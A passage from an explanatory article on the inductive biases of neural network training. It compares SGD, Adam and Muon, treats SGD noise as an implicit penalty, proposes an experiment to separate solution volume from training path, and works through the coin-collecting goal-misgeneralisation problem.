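| error on clean inputs | 0% | 10.9% |
| sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Transformers converged towards the rival solution, while LSTMs mostly memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, Transformers could learn the target only if the term had about the right strength.

The experiment supports the paper's claim that Transformers have a bias towards less sensitive functions, but the rival solution has a slightly lower error, and with unlimited data a loss based on probabilities would be lower for the rival. The added reward also changes which weights have a low loss, so its success does not show whether the original bias came from volume or from the path.

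### Different optimisers on the same data

A solution's volume does not depend on the optimiser, so if different optimisers consistently produce different outcomes, at least one of them does not select solutions by volume alone.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD with Adam on the Boolean data of Qiu and colleagues. The core feature was a staircase function of eight bits, and the spurious feature was a single bit that agreed with it 90% of the time. At similar training loss, they retrained the last layer to find out how well the hidden units represented each feature:

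| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| correlation with core feature after retraining | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| correlation with spurious feature after retraining | 0.78 | 0.36 |

They explain the difference with a simpler problem in two dimensions. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The horizontal position has the stronger signal. They prove that with gradient flow every hidden unit ends up aligned with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight vertical line. Sign gradient descent, which is Adam without its running averages, takes equally large steps for the weaker vertical signal. Many units therefore also learn to use the vertical position, and the boundary bends around the left cluster. When the clusters are well separated, the bent boundary has the lower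 error.

Adam's advantage depends on the data, however. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, each marked with a pixel whose position also identified the digit. They compared SGD with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each update so that all its directions have equal strength, much as egalitarian gradient descent does. When the pixel was faint, SGD, which learned the digit shapes first, reached a higher best accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. SGD tends to learn the stronger feature first, whether or not it is the one people want, while Muon learns both at a similar rate.

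These comparisons mostly examine networks during training or at similar loss. Dragutinović and colleagues also test a cleaner case where both methods fit the training data perfectly. Seven input sources each represent the numbers 1 to 4 with their own set of four vectors, and seven output channels must all produce the same vector for a given number. Each source has its own input layer, each channel has its own output layer, and a shared 64 × 64 layer connects them. The network has no activation functions. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-channel pairs.

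SGD found a shared solution that also worked for the 35 unseen pairs. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, fitted the 14 training pairs separately and failed on the unseen ones. The shared layer had an effective rank of about 4 after SGD, which is all the task needs, and a much higher effective rank after spectral gradient descent.

Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that fail on the unseen pairs probably occupy most of the volume, yet SGD succeeded on these pairs. As in Alexander and colleagues' theorem about width, a very wide network with random Gaussian weights has independent outputs for different pairs, so fitting the training pairs should not help it predict the unseen ones. This argument is exact only for infinite width and a fixed accuracy of fit, and nobody has sampled fitting solutions for the actual network.

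Dragutinović and colleagues saw a similar difference in a two-layer Transformer. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD did nearly as well on the unseen step of −2 as on the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on it.

### The same function inside different networks

Two solutions can also compute the same function on every input and differ only in their weights. The simplest example is the network a·b·x from the previous section, trained on labels y = x + e, where e is random noise. SGD drifts along the curve ab = 1 to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

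*Learning the identity* derives these points from the average squared length of the gradient. For one example, the loss is (y − abx)². On the curve, y − abx is just the noise e, so the two components of the gradient are

−2e·b·x for a, and −2e·a·x for b

If x and e are independent with variance 1, the average squared length is 4(a² + b²), which equals 4(a² + 1/a²) on the curve. This is smallest at a = ±1, where it equals 8. At a = 4 it is about 64.

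This length matters because SGD takes finite steps. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η ends very close to where a continuous path would end on a slightly modified loss, which is the original loss plus η/4 times the squared length of its gradient. In SGD, this added penalty is averaged over minibatches, and it is positive even where the population gradient is zero because the gradients of single batches are not. For η = 0.01 and one example per batch, the penalty is 0.02 at a = b = 1 and 0.16 at a = 4, b = ¼. The penalty predicts which way SGD drifts, but the paper does not prove that SGD converges to the penalty's minimum.

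Volume also mildly favours a = b = ±1, but a version with several inputs distinguishes between the two explanations. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, and it fits best whenever W₂W₁ is the identity. The population loss depends on the total variance of the label noise but not on how that variance is divided among the outputs, so changing the division leaves the loss surface, and therefore the volume of every solution, unchanged.

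The penalty does change. If each output i has noise variance vᵢ and the average variance is 1, then for diagonal matrices the penalty is proportional to the sum of gᵢ + vᵢ/gᵢ, where gᵢ is the square of the ith entry of W₁. It is smallest when gᵢ = √vᵢ, so the entries of W₁ should be the fourth roots of the noise variances, or about 1.12 and 0.80 for variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Networks trained with SGD closely matched the general form of this prediction.

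This is unusually clean evidence that SGD's noise can determine which of several solutions with identical loss a network learns. But these solutions all compute the same function, so they generalise equally well.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies an example that is harder to analyse. Users of the website Picbreeder bred small networks that draw pictures, such as a skull, by choosing among mutated versions. Many units in these networks correspond to recognisable parts of the picture. Gradient training can reproduce the same picture, but it scatters the parts over many units. Keeping the original sparse connections and retraining the other weights recovered only some of the structure. Training therefore does not find the clean solution, even though one exists. Either account would predict this if such networks are both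 rare and hard to reach.

### A design that would separate the two accounts

An experimenter could avoid measuring volumes by choosing two solutions whose volumes are equal by symmetry. The solutions could be two three-bit parities, A and B, that share no bits, with the data restricted to inputs on which they agree. Before that restriction, in half of the examples each bit of A would be biased towards +1, with mean ½, and the bits of B would be uniform. In the other half, A and B would swap roles.

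A and B are interchangeable in the full training set, so a standard network has the same expected solution volume for each. The order of the examples can still favour one of them. Among the examples with biased A bits, the product of a bit and the label averages ½ × ½ = 0.25 for each bit of A and zero for each bit of B. Detecting the A bits takes on the order of 16 examples, times a logarithmic factor.

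The experimenter would train some networks on the A half first and others on the B half first, then train all of them on the full set until they fit every example. The experimenter would then test them on inputs where A and B disagree. If volume alone determined which parity a network learned, the order would make no difference, and networks would learn each parity about equally often across many runs. If gradient signal determined it, networks would tend to learn whichever parity they could detect first.

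A positive result would show that the training path can decide between solutions of equal volume, but not how often it does so in ordinary training on shuffled data. In a harder test, one solution would be easier to reach and the other would have the larger volume, so the two accounts would predict different outcomes. This test would require measuring both volumes in advance, for example with the sampling method that Pakman and colleagues used for binary weights.

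### The coin problem

In one experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the right. "Move right" and "go to the coin" had fitted the training data equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong one.

Levine turned this into a mathematical problem. The game takes place on a line, and a two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play through gradient descent on the logistic loss. In a fraction ε of the training episodes, the coin is in a random position. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right in a state where the two policies disagree.

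For linear policies, the answer depends on how the input is encoded and not on the starting weights. Suppose ε = 0, there are ten positions, and the coin is always at position 10. The policy receives the constant 1 and the signed distance d to the coin, and moves right when w₀ + w₁d is positive. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin, which here means that (w₀, w₁) ends up proportional to (1, d_min), where d_min is the smallest distance seen in training. If the coin is then placed five steps to the left, the policy's choice depends on the units of distance:

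| unit of distance | d_min | final score | gradient descent | random fitting weights that go to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one step | 1 | 1 − 1 × 5 = −4 | goes to the coin | 88% |
| the length of the level | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | moves right | 22% |

The last column gives the share of Gaussian weights that fit the training data and also produce a policy that goes to the coin in the new state. In both rows, gradient descent always gives the policy with the largest volume, whereas sampling by volume would give a mixture of policies.

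Very wide networks also follow the linear answer in the standard infinite-width limits, if training converges as those theories assume. In September 2026, Levine listed the finite-width problem as open for every ε, including zero, even with only two hidden units.
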